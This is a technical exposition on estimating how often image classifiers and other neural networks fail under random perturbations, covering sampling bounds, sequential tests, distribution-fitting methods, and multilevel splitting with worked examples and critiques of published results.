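Random sampling cannot show that the failure set is empty, however many draws pass without a failure, because the sample may have missed a few failures. In *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, Downing and Bultan (2023) regard this as a key drawback of sampling. The confidence level also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for a wrong choice of perturbation distribution. Wang and colleagues (2025) address this second problem by learning which distribution within a permitted family gives the lowest average-case robustness.

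### The average over many images

Plain sampling is often good enough for estimating the average of $p(x)$ over images, because this average is usually far larger than $p(x)$ on a typical image. The tester picks a random image, applies one random perturbation and repeats with a new image. Each trial produces a failure with probability equal to the average, so the same error formula applies.

Suppose a large collection has the same mix as the earlier example, where $p(x)$ is 0.3 for 1% of the images and $10^{-6}$ for the rest. Estimating the average of 0.003 to within 10% takes about 33,000 draws. Estimating $p(x)$ for a single robust image to the same relative accuracy takes $10^8$ draws, 3,000 times as many. Rare-event methods such as multilevel splitting are designed for estimating probabilities this small.

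If labelled images are scarce, the tester can perturb each one several times. With $M$ images and $n$ draws on each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{Mn}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Even with unlimited draws per image, the estimate in the example would require about 9,900 images, because the sample has to include enough fragile ones.

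Real networks can be similarly uneven. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) estimated failure probabilities for CIFAR-10 test images under small random pixel noise. For trucks, the average was 0.61%, with a standard deviation between images of 4.26 percentage points. A network would produce almost the same figures if it failed on 30% of noise draws for one truck image in fifty and never failed on the others.

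### Stopping early

A tester who only wants to know whether $p(x)$ is below some threshold $\theta$ can often stop sampling long before the estimate is precise. Baluta and colleagues' program, PROVERO, works as follows for $\theta = 0.1$.

1. Pick two values below the threshold, such as 0.03 and 0.06, and make enough draws to tell them apart. A low failure count rules out $p$ above 0.06, so the program answers "yes" and stops.
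2. Otherwise pick two values above the threshold, such as 0.15 and 0.25. A high count rules out $p$ below 0.15, so the program answers "no" and stops.
3. If neither test settles the matter, move the outer values closer to the threshold and repeat. The last test separates $\theta$ from $\theta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a margin of error that the tester chooses.

The number of draws for each test comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit the chance that an observed fraction is far from its true value. Distinguishing 0.15 from 0.25 with a 1% chance of error takes about 870 draws, while distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million. The program divides the permitted chance of error among all the tests it might run, so stopping early does not invalidate the answer. The method assumes only that the draws are independent.

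For $\theta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, Baluta and colleagues calculate that a fixed-size estimate needs 55 million draws, while PROVERO needs 4,246 if the true failure probability is 0.3. On 33 MNIST networks, with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, PROVERO averaged 80,424 draws per test, 687 times fewer than the fixed-size method. This ratio somewhat overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the fixed-size formula requires more draws than necessary. The usual normal approximation requires at most 6.6 million draws for the same precision.

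A "yes" from PROVERO in the MNIST experiment rules out only values of $p$ above $\theta + \eta = 0.0011$. About 4,200 draws without a failure would rule out the same values with the same 99% confidence. PROVERO's additional draws make it less likely to reject a good classifier. A classifier with $p = 0.0001$ gets a "yes" at least 99% of the time but would fail the simpler test about a third of the time.

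In *PRoA*, Zhang and colleagues let the program check its result after every draw. They use an *adaptive Hoeffding bound*, a margin around the observed fraction that holds at all sample sizes at once with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The program certifies the image once the observed failure rate plus $\varepsilon$ is at most the tolerated rate, which Zhang and colleagues set at 5%. It rejects the image once the observed rate minus $\varepsilon$ exceeds 5%. The bound holds for any network if the draws are independent, and it works for rotations, shifts, blur and colour changes.

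PRoA counts failures conservatively. Let $d$ be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the original image. If every class's probability changes by less than $d$, the predicted class stays the same. PRoA counts any larger change as a failure, even though some of these changes don't alter the prediction, so it may fail to certify an image that qualifies. It compares against the network's original prediction, which the tester still has to check against the true label.

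Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images. With rotations of up to 35 degrees, its accuracy was 76.8% on random draws and 26.9% under grid search, and PRoA certified 32.0% of images at 99.99% confidence. With shifts of up to 30%, accuracy was 89.6% on random draws and 62.8% under grid search, and PRoA certified 79.4% of images. Many images therefore failed on at least one shift but on fewer than 5% of all shifts. On an ImageNet network, rotation tests took an average of 5,820 draws per image.

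The number of draws needed is reasonable for a tolerance of 5%, but it rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. The table gives this number at 95% confidence when no draw fails.

| Failure probability to rule out | Exact binomial bound, $N$ fixed in advance | PRoA's adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 2,400 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6.5 million |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | about 7 trillion |

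Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, one quarter, even when failures are so rare that the variance is close to zero. The number of samples it requires therefore grows with $1/p^2$, while the number required by the exact bound grows with $1/p$. Being able to stop at any time accounts for only a small part of the difference.

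### Using the size of the output change

Counting failures discards information, because a draw that nearly fails counts the same as one that leaves the output untouched. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, instead record $Z$, the largest change in any class's probability. They use the same half-gap $d$ as PRoA, so $P(Z \ge d)$ is an upper limit on the chance of a changed answer. The *Cramér–Chernoff bound* states that, for every positive $t$,

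$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

The program tries 500 values of $t$ and keeps the smallest bound. If typical changes are well below $d$, this bound can be tiny even though no draw came near failure.

The inequality is exact, but it contains an expectation that the program has to replace with a sample average. If the average is too low, the bound is too low as well. Pautov and colleagues therefore compute 30 bounds from 200 draws each, take the largest and divide it by 0.9. They prove that the result is very unlikely to be too low, provided that $e^{tZ}$ has a right-skewed distribution and a standard deviation roughly equal to its mean. If the two are exactly equal, their formula gives a chance of error below $(1/3)^{30}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

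Rare, abrupt failures break that condition. Classifier A, from the earlier table, fails on one rotation in ten thousand. Suppose its output hardly changes at any other angle. There is then a 55% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the failing band, in which case the program reports a bound near zero although the true probability is $10^{-4}$. For large $t$, the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about 100 times its mean in this example, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The problem can't be detected from a sample that misses the band, because only draws inside the band would show it.

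For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, Pautov and colleagues certified a failure probability below $10^{-10}$ for 64.6% of 500 images. A coarse grid search found no failure on 73.4% of the images. If 6,000 random draws produce no failures, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure probability is $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so lowering the bound to $10^{-10}$ depends on the assumed distribution.

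Their own table gives reason to doubt the certificates. For combined changes of scale and brightness, they certified 10.4% of images at $10^{-10}$, but only 10.2% survived the grid search. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed at a grid point. A coarse grid would be very unlikely to hit a failure region as small as the certificate implies. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still relies on the method to certify compressed networks.

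### Fitting a normal curve

Levy and Katz's method, RoMA, extrapolates from about 1,000 draws per image. For each draw, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It then fits a normal curve to these values and takes the area above a threshold, 60% in their experiments, as the failure probability. They exclude errors made with less confidence because, they argue, a safety-critical system should warn its operator about them.

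For one image, the recorded values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of 4%. Counting the draws that failed would have worked just as well for this image, but the curve is useful when the threshold is so far above the mean that no draw reaches it.

Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed Levy and Katz's check for normality on the raw values. For the rest, they apply the *Box–Cox transformation*, which replaces each value $v$ with $(v^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, or with $\ln v$ when $\lambda = 0$. Software chooses the $\lambda$ that brings the values closest to a normal distribution. In one run over the whole test set, 90.48% of images passed either before or after the transformation, and the method produced no estimate for the others.

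The *Anderson–Darling test* checks for normality by measuring how far the sample's distribution is from a normal one, with extra weight on the tails. Levy and Katz accept a sample if its significance value is above 0.15 and argue that this guarantees a sound result. The test can detect lopsided or two-peaked samples. However, passing it means only that the sample contains no strong evidence against normality, and smaller samples pass more easily because they contain less evidence.

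The test also has no data beyond the most extreme draw. A thousand draws from a normal distribution seldom reach four standard deviations above the mean, but a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a threshold at six. Suppose the values follow a normal curve with the threshold at six standard deviations, except that one perturbation in 10,000 causes a confident error. A thousand draws miss every such error 90% of the time. When they do, the sample looks normal and RoMA reports roughly $10^{-9}$, although the true probability is $10^{-4}$, or 100,000 times higher.

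Even if the distribution is normal, estimates of its mean and standard deviation from a thousand draws have some error. At six standard deviations from the mean, that error alone gives a 95% interval for the tail probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ to $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks and found differences of at most one percentage point. The true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%, so counting failures in a few hundred random samples would have been enough. In another test, on sentences with typing errors, the values failed the normality check, but RoMA's estimate of 94.44% correct was still close to the exact 94.61%. Both comparisons support RoMA for common failures but provide no evidence about rare ones.

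Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless propose using RoMA to certify an emergency braking system at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, and cite the agreement to within one percentage point as evidence for the method. An error of one percentage point is ten million times that target. They acknowledge the method's "strict dependence" on normality and suggest narrowing the perturbation set when the normality check fails. The certificate would then cover road conditions chosen because they suit the statistics, and repeating the check would also make it more likely to pass by chance.

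Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality to combine results from many images, and they say it lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, the calculation gives $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images.

### Proving part of the set safe

Some recent work reduces the number of draws without assuming a shape for the tail. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software in general, calculates that sampling alone needs about 3 billion runs without a failure to show a failure probability below $10^{-9}$. It instead samples only the region that program analysis has left unresolved. If that region has probability $w$, the number of runs needed falls by a factor of $1/w$.

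The same arithmetic applies to rotations. If a verifier proves that slices containing 99% of the probability have no failures, the tester can establish an overall limit of $10^{-6}$ by showing that fewer than one in 10,000 draws from the remaining slices fail. That takes 30,000 draws without a failure instead of 3 million.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the failure probability without sampling. Its algorithm splits the input region into pieces, uses a verifier to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided, and adds up the probabilities for each label to get the limits. It keeps splitting until the undecided pieces have less than a chosen total probability. This suits a perturbation set with two or three parameters, but sampling remains the practical choice for pixel noise.

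## Multilevel splitting for rare failures

*Multilevel splitting* uses the near misses that plain sampling ignores. It keeps the samples that came closest to failure, copies them and explores from the copies, so it approaches failure in stages. It estimates $p(x)$ by multiplying together the fraction of samples that got closer to failure at each stage.

Splitting comes from nuclear physics. Kahn and Harris (1951), in *Estimation of Particle Transmission by Random Sampling*, wanted to know how many particles get through a shield. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, dates their paper to a symposium in June 1949 and places it among work on thick radiation shields by a group that included John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Hardly any simulated neutrons cross a thick shield, so a splitting program replaces each neutron that gets partway through with several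 copies, each carrying a share of the original's weight, and continues from there.

For an image classifier, the score that comes with every answer takes the place of depth in the shield. Splitting needs such a number, one that rises as failure approaches. *SCARCE* (2026) applies splitting to the rare conversations in which a language model breaks its safety rules, and has to learn the number from data because no natural score exists.

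### The adaptive algorithm

Take a rising series of score levels, $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. A perturbation that causes a failure has a score above every earlier level, so

$$p(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\bigl(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\bigr).$$

If the levels are close together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. For a given number of levels, the estimate is most precise when all the factors are equal, but placing the levels that way in advance would require knowing how the scores are distributed. Webb and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which sets each level from the samples it has at the time:

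1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores. The new level is the score that a fraction $\rho$ of the samples reach, or zero if that score is above zero. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it is the 1,000th highest score.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of samples at or above the new level. Unless there are ties, this fraction is $\rho$ at every level before the last.
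4. If the estimate has fallen below a floor, $P_{\min}$, stop and report zero. Otherwise, if the level is zero, stop and report the estimate.
5. Discard the samples below the level. Draw $N$ new ones from the survivors with replacement, so that each survivor appears about $1/\rho$ times.
6. Move every copy by $M$ MCMC steps that keep it at or above the level, and go back to step 2.

Webb and colleagues added the floor. If the failure set is empty, the level rises towards the highest score in the perturbation set but never reaches zero, so the program would run forever without a floor.

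Step 6 moves the samples to new perturbations. Without it, every sample would be a copy of one of the first $N$ draws, and the level could never rise above the highest score among them. For a uniform perturbation distribution, one MCMC step adds a small random change to the perturbation and runs the classifier on the result. The program accepts the change if the new perturbation is still in the perturbation set and its score is at or above the level. Otherwise it keeps the old perturbation. If the distribution has a non-uniform density $q$, the program also rejects some moves to less likely perturbations. It accepts a move from $\delta$ to $\delta'$ that passes the first two checks with probability $\min(1, q(\delta')/q(\delta))$. Under this rule (*Metropolis–Hastings*), moves between any two perturbations are equally frequent in both directions, so samples that start with the perturbation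 distribution restricted to scores at or above the level keep that distribution.

Large random changes usually put the copies below the level, and small ones leave them bunched around their original. Webb and colleagues tune the size of the change separately for each sample, aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%, a figure from the theory of random walks in many dimensions.

### A worked example

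Suppose noise makes the classifier misread a speed-limit sign with probability $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the tester uses $\rho = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$. In the first round, the 1,000th highest score might be −2.1, which becomes the first level. The levels then rise to, say, −1.5, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, each passed by a tenth of the samples. In the seventh round, 3,000 of the 10,000 samples have scores of zero or more. The estimate is

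$$0.1^6 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

If the samples at each level were independent, each factor $P_k$ would have the relative variance of a plain Monte Carlo estimate, $(1-P_k)/(N P_k)$. Relative variances approximately add when estimates are multiplied, so the relative error of the product would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} + \frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)} \approx 7.5\%.$$

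This calculation treats the levels as fixed and the fractions as random, whereas the adaptive version fixes the fractions and lets the levels vary randomly. Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, for large $N$, the adaptive version has the same error as optimally placed fixed levels. They also show that imperfect MCMC moves can only increase this error. The increase is large if, after the moves, some samples still have a much better chance of reaching failure than others at the same level.

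With $M = 1{,}000$, six rounds of moves take $6 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 6 \times 10^7$ network calls, while plain sampling needs about $6 \times 10^8$ for the same error. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. Webb and colleagues' program also runs a seventh round after reaching zero, which gives the tester a varied collection of failures to inspect.

| $p(x)$ | Ideal relative error | Calls, splitting | Calls, plain sampling with the same error |
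|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5.4% | $3 \times 10^7$ | $1.1 \times 10^6$ |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 6.9% | $5 \times 10^7$ | $7 \times 10^7$ |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 7.5% | $6 \times 10^7$ | $6 \times 10^8$ |
| $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 9.1% | $9 \times 10^7$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, splitting needs another ten million calls, while the number that plain sampling needs grows almost tenfold. At these settings, splitting is a waste of effort until failures are as rare as a few in a million. Even then, $6 \times 10^7$ calls take 50 hours for a single image at Baluta and colleagues' speed of 0.003 seconds per call.

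A larger $\rho$ gives more levels and a more precise estimate for the same $N$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the example takes 21 rounds of moves, and the ideal error falls from 7.5% to 4.6% using $2.1 \times 10^8$ calls. Keeping $\rho = 0.1$ and raising $N$ to 26,000 gives the same 4.6% error with $1.6 \times 10^8$ calls.

### Tests against plain sampling

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with known answers. A small network with six inputs predicts whether the paths of two cars will collide. The benchmark lists 500 properties that the network should satisfy, each over its own range of inputs, and formal verification has shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 can't. The researchers ran splitting with $\rho = 0.1$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$, and compared it with plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws per property.

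Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Plain sampling also returned zero for 8 of the other 172, presumably because their failure probabilities are around $10^{-10}$ or lower. Splitting found a violation of every one. For the more common violations, the two methods' estimates agreed, and 30 repeated runs of splitting gave almost identical results.

A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, while plain sampling took 3 minutes. Webb and colleagues report the greatest speed-up for properties that are often violated, but much of that speed-up comes from giving plain sampling a fixed budget of $10^{10}$ draws. When one input in a hundred causes a violation, 10,000 draws are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%.

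They then varied the settings, using only properties with failure probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, for which plain sampling gives a reliable reference value. Changing $N$ between 1,000 and 100,000 made no discernible difference to the average estimate. Raising $\rho$ to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, which was worse for rarer violations. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the ideal theory, probably because a larger $\rho$ means more levels and so more rounds of copying. If the moves don't fully separate the copies, the remaining similarity builds up over the rounds. The effect of $M$ fits this explanation, since using 100, 250 or 1,000 moves hardly mattered at $\rho = 0.1$ but mattered a great deal at the higher values.

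The image experiments used uniform noise on every pixel value, with the noise limit $\varepsilon$ varied to make failures more or less rare.

- *MNIST and CIFAR-10.* The classifier was a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units, tested on ten images from each set. Splitting with $N = 10{,}000$ took a few minutes per estimate, while plain sampling with $5 \times 10^9$ draws took about twenty. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more moves, up to 2,000.
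- *CIFAR-100.* The classifier was a DenseNet with about two million parameters. Only 300 samples fitted into the graphics card's memory at once, so Webb and colleagues set $N = 300$. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, against an hour for $5 \times 10^6$ plain draws.

The two methods agreed wherever plain sampling found enough failures for a comparison. On CIFAR-100 the agreement can only have been rough, because at $p = 10^{-6}$ the ideal error with 300 samples is already 42%. An error of that size is hard to see on the plots' logarithmic scale. An estimate within a factor of two is still useful when the probability could be anything from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-30}$.

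For the rarest failures, Webb and colleagues had no independent check and could only show that the estimates stabilized as $M$ increased. This is reasonable evidence that the moves were long enough for the failures the samples reached, but weak evidence about failures the samples never approached.

### Replacing one sample at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a variant called the *last particle* algorithm, where "particle" is another word for sample. Instead of discarding 90% of the samples at each level, it discards only the worst one:

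1. Draw $N$ perturbations and compute their scores.
2. Make the lowest score the new level. If it is above zero, every sample is a failure, so stop.
3. Otherwise discard the lowest sample, copy one of the others at random, and move the copy by $t$ MCMC steps that stay above the level. Go back to step 2.

Each round removes one sample in $N$, so if $K$ rounds of replacement precede the stop, the estimate is $(1 - 1/N)^K$.

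Tit and colleagues also simplify the moves. They generate each perturbation from a list $G$ of independent standard normal numbers. For uniform pixel noise, the perturbed image is $x + \varepsilon(2\Phi(G) - 1)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, applied to each value separately. A move replaces $G$ with

$$\frac{G + rZ}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}},$$

where $Z$ is a fresh list of normal numbers and $r$ sets the size of the step. The result is again standard normal, so the program need only check that the score is still above the level.

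The advantage of this variant is that its random behaviour is known exactly, at least if every replacement is an independent draw from above the level. Measure the progress of a level $\ell$ by

$$\Lambda(\ell) = -\ln P(s > \ell),$$

which increases from 0 at the lowest scores to $\ln(1/p)$ at a score of zero. For a random perturbation with a continuously distributed score, $P(s > \ell)$ evaluated at its own score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its progress therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The lowest of $N$ such values is exponential with mean $1/N$. Exponential variables have no memory, so once the program has replaced the lowest sample, the distances of all $N$ samples above the new level are again independent exponentials with mean 1. Every round thus advances the level by an independent exponential step of mean $1/N$.

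These steps form a *Poisson process* with rate $N$. The number of rounds before the level reaches zero has a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$ for any network, score or number of pixels.

### A verdict from two samples

Tit and colleagues use this result to decide whether $p(x)$ is below a critical value $p_c$. The program runs for at most $m$ rounds. It rejects the image if it reaches failure before then, and certifies the image if the level is still at or below zero after round $m$. They choose $m$ so that a Poisson count with mean $N\ln(1/p_c)$ reaches $m$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If $p(x)$ is above $p_c$, the mean is lower and the count is even less likely to reach $m$, so the chance of wrongly certifying the image is at most $\alpha$.

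For $N = 2$, $p_c = 10^{-10}$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the mean is 46 and $m$ is 64. With about 50 moves per round, the test takes at most around 3,200 network calls. Plain sampling would need $4.6 \times 10^{10}$ draws without a failure to support the same claim. Lowering $p_c$ to $10^{-30}$ raises $m$ only to 167, because the number of calls grows with $\log(1/p_c)$ rather than with $1/p_c$, as it does in plain sampling.

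Two samples are nevertheless useless for measuring $p(x)$. Suppose it is exactly $10^{-10}$. The number of rounds then has a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 6.8, and each round halves the estimate, so a deviation of one standard deviation changes it by a factor of about 100. At least half of all runs report $2^{-46} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-14}$ or less, which is 7,000 times too low. The average over many runs is correct only because a few runs stop early and report far too much. In general, the Poisson distribution gives a relative standard error of

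$$\sqrt{p^{-1/N} - 1},$$

which for $N = 2$ and $p = 10^{-10}$ is about 316, or 31,600%.

Such errors don't change the verdict if the true probability is far enough from $p_c$. With two samples, a classifier needs a failure probability of about $7 \times 10^{-17}$ to have a 90% chance of being certified at $p_c = 10^{-10}$, which is more than a million times below the limit. With $N = 20$, about $1.8 \times 10^{-12}$ is enough, but $m$ rises to 512. Tit and colleagues accept two samples because they aim to imitate formal verification. If the program rejects an image with $p = 10^{-12}$, it is wrong about $p_c$, but it has found a real failure, and a formal verifier would also have rejected the image.

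Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer calls than Webb and colleagues' method. Most of this saving comes from less demanding settings, with two samples instead of a thousand or more and 50 moves instead of 1,000. To estimate $p = 10^{-10}$ with an ideal error of 10%, the last particle algorithm needs about 2,300 samples and 53,000 rounds, or 2.7 million calls at 50 moves per round. The ordinary version with $\rho = 0.1$ and the same 50 moves needs about 4 million calls. It may well finish sooner, because a graphics card can process those calls in 450 successive batches of 9,000 images, whereas the last particle algorithm makes its calls one after another. Tit and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and partly offset it by processing several photographs at once.

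### Comparisons with formal verification

Both groups checked their verdicts against verifiers. Webb and colleagues did this on an MNIST network during a form of robust training devised by Wong and Kolter, which also produces certificates. The network had 100 rounds of ordinary training, then 100 rounds of robust training to protect it against noise of up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At several points they estimated $p(x)$ for 50 test images at noise limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before the robust training began. The robust training helped at 0.2 and initially at 0.3, but after about 20 rounds the failure probabilities at 0.3 began to rise again. Testing only at 0.1, the noise limit used in training, would have missed this rise.

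Like grid accuracy, the share of images for which splitting reports a failure probability of zero is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while the certified share is a lower limit. Webb and colleagues could compute certificates only at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and only from round 32 of the robust training onwards. In the other cases, certification ran out of memory on the graphics card, but splitting did not.

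Tit and colleagues compared the last particle test with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete, on four MNIST networks. They used two samples and 40 moves per round, with $p_c = 10^{-35}$.

| Noise limit $\varepsilon$ | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by last particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true worst-case figure lies between the two columns. At 0.015 this range is fairly informative, but at 0.1 it runs from 22% to 85%. The last particle test took about a second, and DeepPoly took between 6 and 9 seconds. Larger noise made DeepPoly slower but made the last particle test slightly faster, because that test stops as soon as it reaches failure.

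Tit and colleagues had no verifier for comparison on ImageNet. With $p_c = 10^{-15}$ and 20 moves per round, they tested 100 images that each network classified correctly. They certified 81% of the images for ResNet50 at a noise limit of 0.02 and 59% at 0.06, compared with 71% and 50% for the smaller MobileNet. The method took an average of between 1,037 and 1,537 calls per image, or 15 to 34 seconds. Plain sampling would need $3 \times 10^{15}$ draws to establish the same limit at 95% confidence. These certificates are little evidence of resistance to attacks, because ordinarily trained ImageNet networks are probably as vulnerable to gradient search as the CIFAR-10 network in PRBench.

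The most revealing comparison is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because the verifier used there was complete. Its 45 networks and 5 properties give 225 cases. Tit and colleagues set $p_c$ to $10^{-50}$ and used two samples and 40 moves per round.

| | Verifier: property holds | Verifier: property fails | Verifier: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last particle certifies | 107 | 9 | 2 |
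| Last particle rejects | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The program rejects a property only when it finds a violation, so it cannot reject a property that holds. Its four rejections where the verifier returned no answer are therefore reliable. It wrongly certified nine of the 112 properties that fail (8%), and ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine cases to a $p_c$ that was still not low enough. This is hard to believe, because the networks have only five inputs. A five-dimensional cube with $10^{-50}$ of the total volume has sides one ten-billionth as long as the range of each input. Neural networks normally use single-precision numbers with about seven significant digits, which could hardly represent such a region. It seems more likely that the two samples moved towards the wrong peak in the score and got stuck there, or that some of the verifier's nine answers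 were wrong. If the samples got stuck, the replacements were not independent draws from above the level, and the 1% error limit did not apply.

### What the guarantees assume

All the error formulas above depend on perfect resampling, where each new sample is an independent draw from the perturbation distribution restricted to scores above the level. Under this assumption, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased however many samples the program replaces in each round. They call the assumption "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint". Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce bias and correlations between samples that vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity. Bréhier and colleagues also announce a proof of unbiasedness in a much more general setting, but their results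 on variance and the amount of computation still depend on perfect resampling.

Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of their levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves $t$ increases. The proof doesn't show how many moves are enough for a particular network, and their choice of 20 to 50 is a practical one. The 1% error rate in their test therefore applies to an ideal procedure, which the program only approximates. Repeated runs show how much the results vary at random, but not whether all the runs share an error. The ten identical ACAS Xu runs may be an example of such a shared error.

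The theory also requires that scores be continuously distributed below zero. If many perturbations share the same score, they can't be ranked and the level may stop rising. This can happen when the score is based on class probabilities, which computers round to exactly 0 or 1 when the network is very confident. Using the raw outputs $z_i$ instead makes such ties less likely.

An answer of "below $P_{\min}$" can be wrong if the samples have missed a region of failures. Webb and colleagues note that stopping early is safe because any estimate the program might eventually have produced would also be below $P_{\min}$, but this does not bound the true probability. They attach no confidence level to the answer, whereas Tit and colleagues use $\alpha$ to quantify confidence in the ideal case.

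Failures can exist even when the method's answer is correct. Webb and colleagues point out that the failure set may have a probability below $P_{\min}$, or exactly zero, and that their method may not suit situations with an effective adversary. Under pixel noise, a set with such a low probability can still span most of each pixel's permitted range. In the robust-training experiment, $P_{\min}$ was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Suppose the network fails whenever the noise in each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels lies in a certain 72% of its permitted range. The probability of that is $0.72^{784} \approx 10^{-112}$, so the program would correctly report zero.

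Even a large reduction in the floor $P_{\min}$ helps only a little. To detect a failure region that covers 1% of each pixel's range, $P_{\min}$ would have to be below $10^{-1568}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the program would need about 1,568 levels and 16 billion network calls for one handwritten digit.

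## Gradient-guided and importance sampling, and how rare-event estimates go wrong

Most of the computation in multilevel splitting goes into the random moves that separate the copied samples. When an input has thousands of pixel values, a random change barely alters the score, which is also why random noise is a weak way to search for failures. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient of the network's score to make each move more effective.

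### From hard levels to a smooth weighting

Gradient-guided moves need a smooth distribution, but splitting uses one that drops abruptly to zero below the current level. Tit and colleagues replace the levels with a weight that falls off gradually. As in their 2021 algorithm, each perturbation comes from a list $G$ of independent standard normal numbers. They define

$$V(G) = \max(0, -s(G)),$$

which is zero for a failure and otherwise measures how far the score is below zero. Each list then gets the weight $e^{-\beta V(G)}$. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are 1 and the distribution is the original one. As $\beta$ grows, the weight shifts towards failures until nothing else is left, so the average weight falls from 1 to $p(x)$. The program raises $\beta$ in steps, $0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K = \infty$, and multiplies the ratios between successive averages:

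$$p(x) = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\!\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(G)}\right].$$

The algorithm has the same overall shape as splitting:

1. Draw $N$ lists and compute their scores.
2. Choose the next $\beta$ and give each sample the weight $w = e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(G)}$. Multiply the running estimate by the average of these weights.
3. Keep each sample with probability $w$ divided by the largest weight, and replace the discarded ones with copies of survivors.
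4. Move every sample by $T$ gradient-guided steps and go back to step 2. Once a set share of the samples are failures, multiply the estimate by that share and stop.

For example, if $\beta$ rises from 1 to 1.5, a sample with a score of −2 gets a weight of 0.37, one with a score of −0.2 gets 0.90, and a failure gets 1. The program picks each $\beta$ so that the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a fixed fraction of $N$. Tit and colleagues found that 80% to 95% of $N$ works well. A hard level that keeps a tenth of the samples has an effective sample size of 10% of $N$, so the smooth version takes smaller steps and needs more of them.

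The moves use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats each sample as a ball rolling over a landscape of height $U(G) = \beta V(G) + \lVert G\rVert^2/2$. The program gives the ball a random velocity $P$ and then repeats three updates $L$ times, with a small time step $h$:

$$P \leftarrow P - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(G), \qquad G \leftarrow G + hP, \qquad P \leftarrow P - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(G).$$

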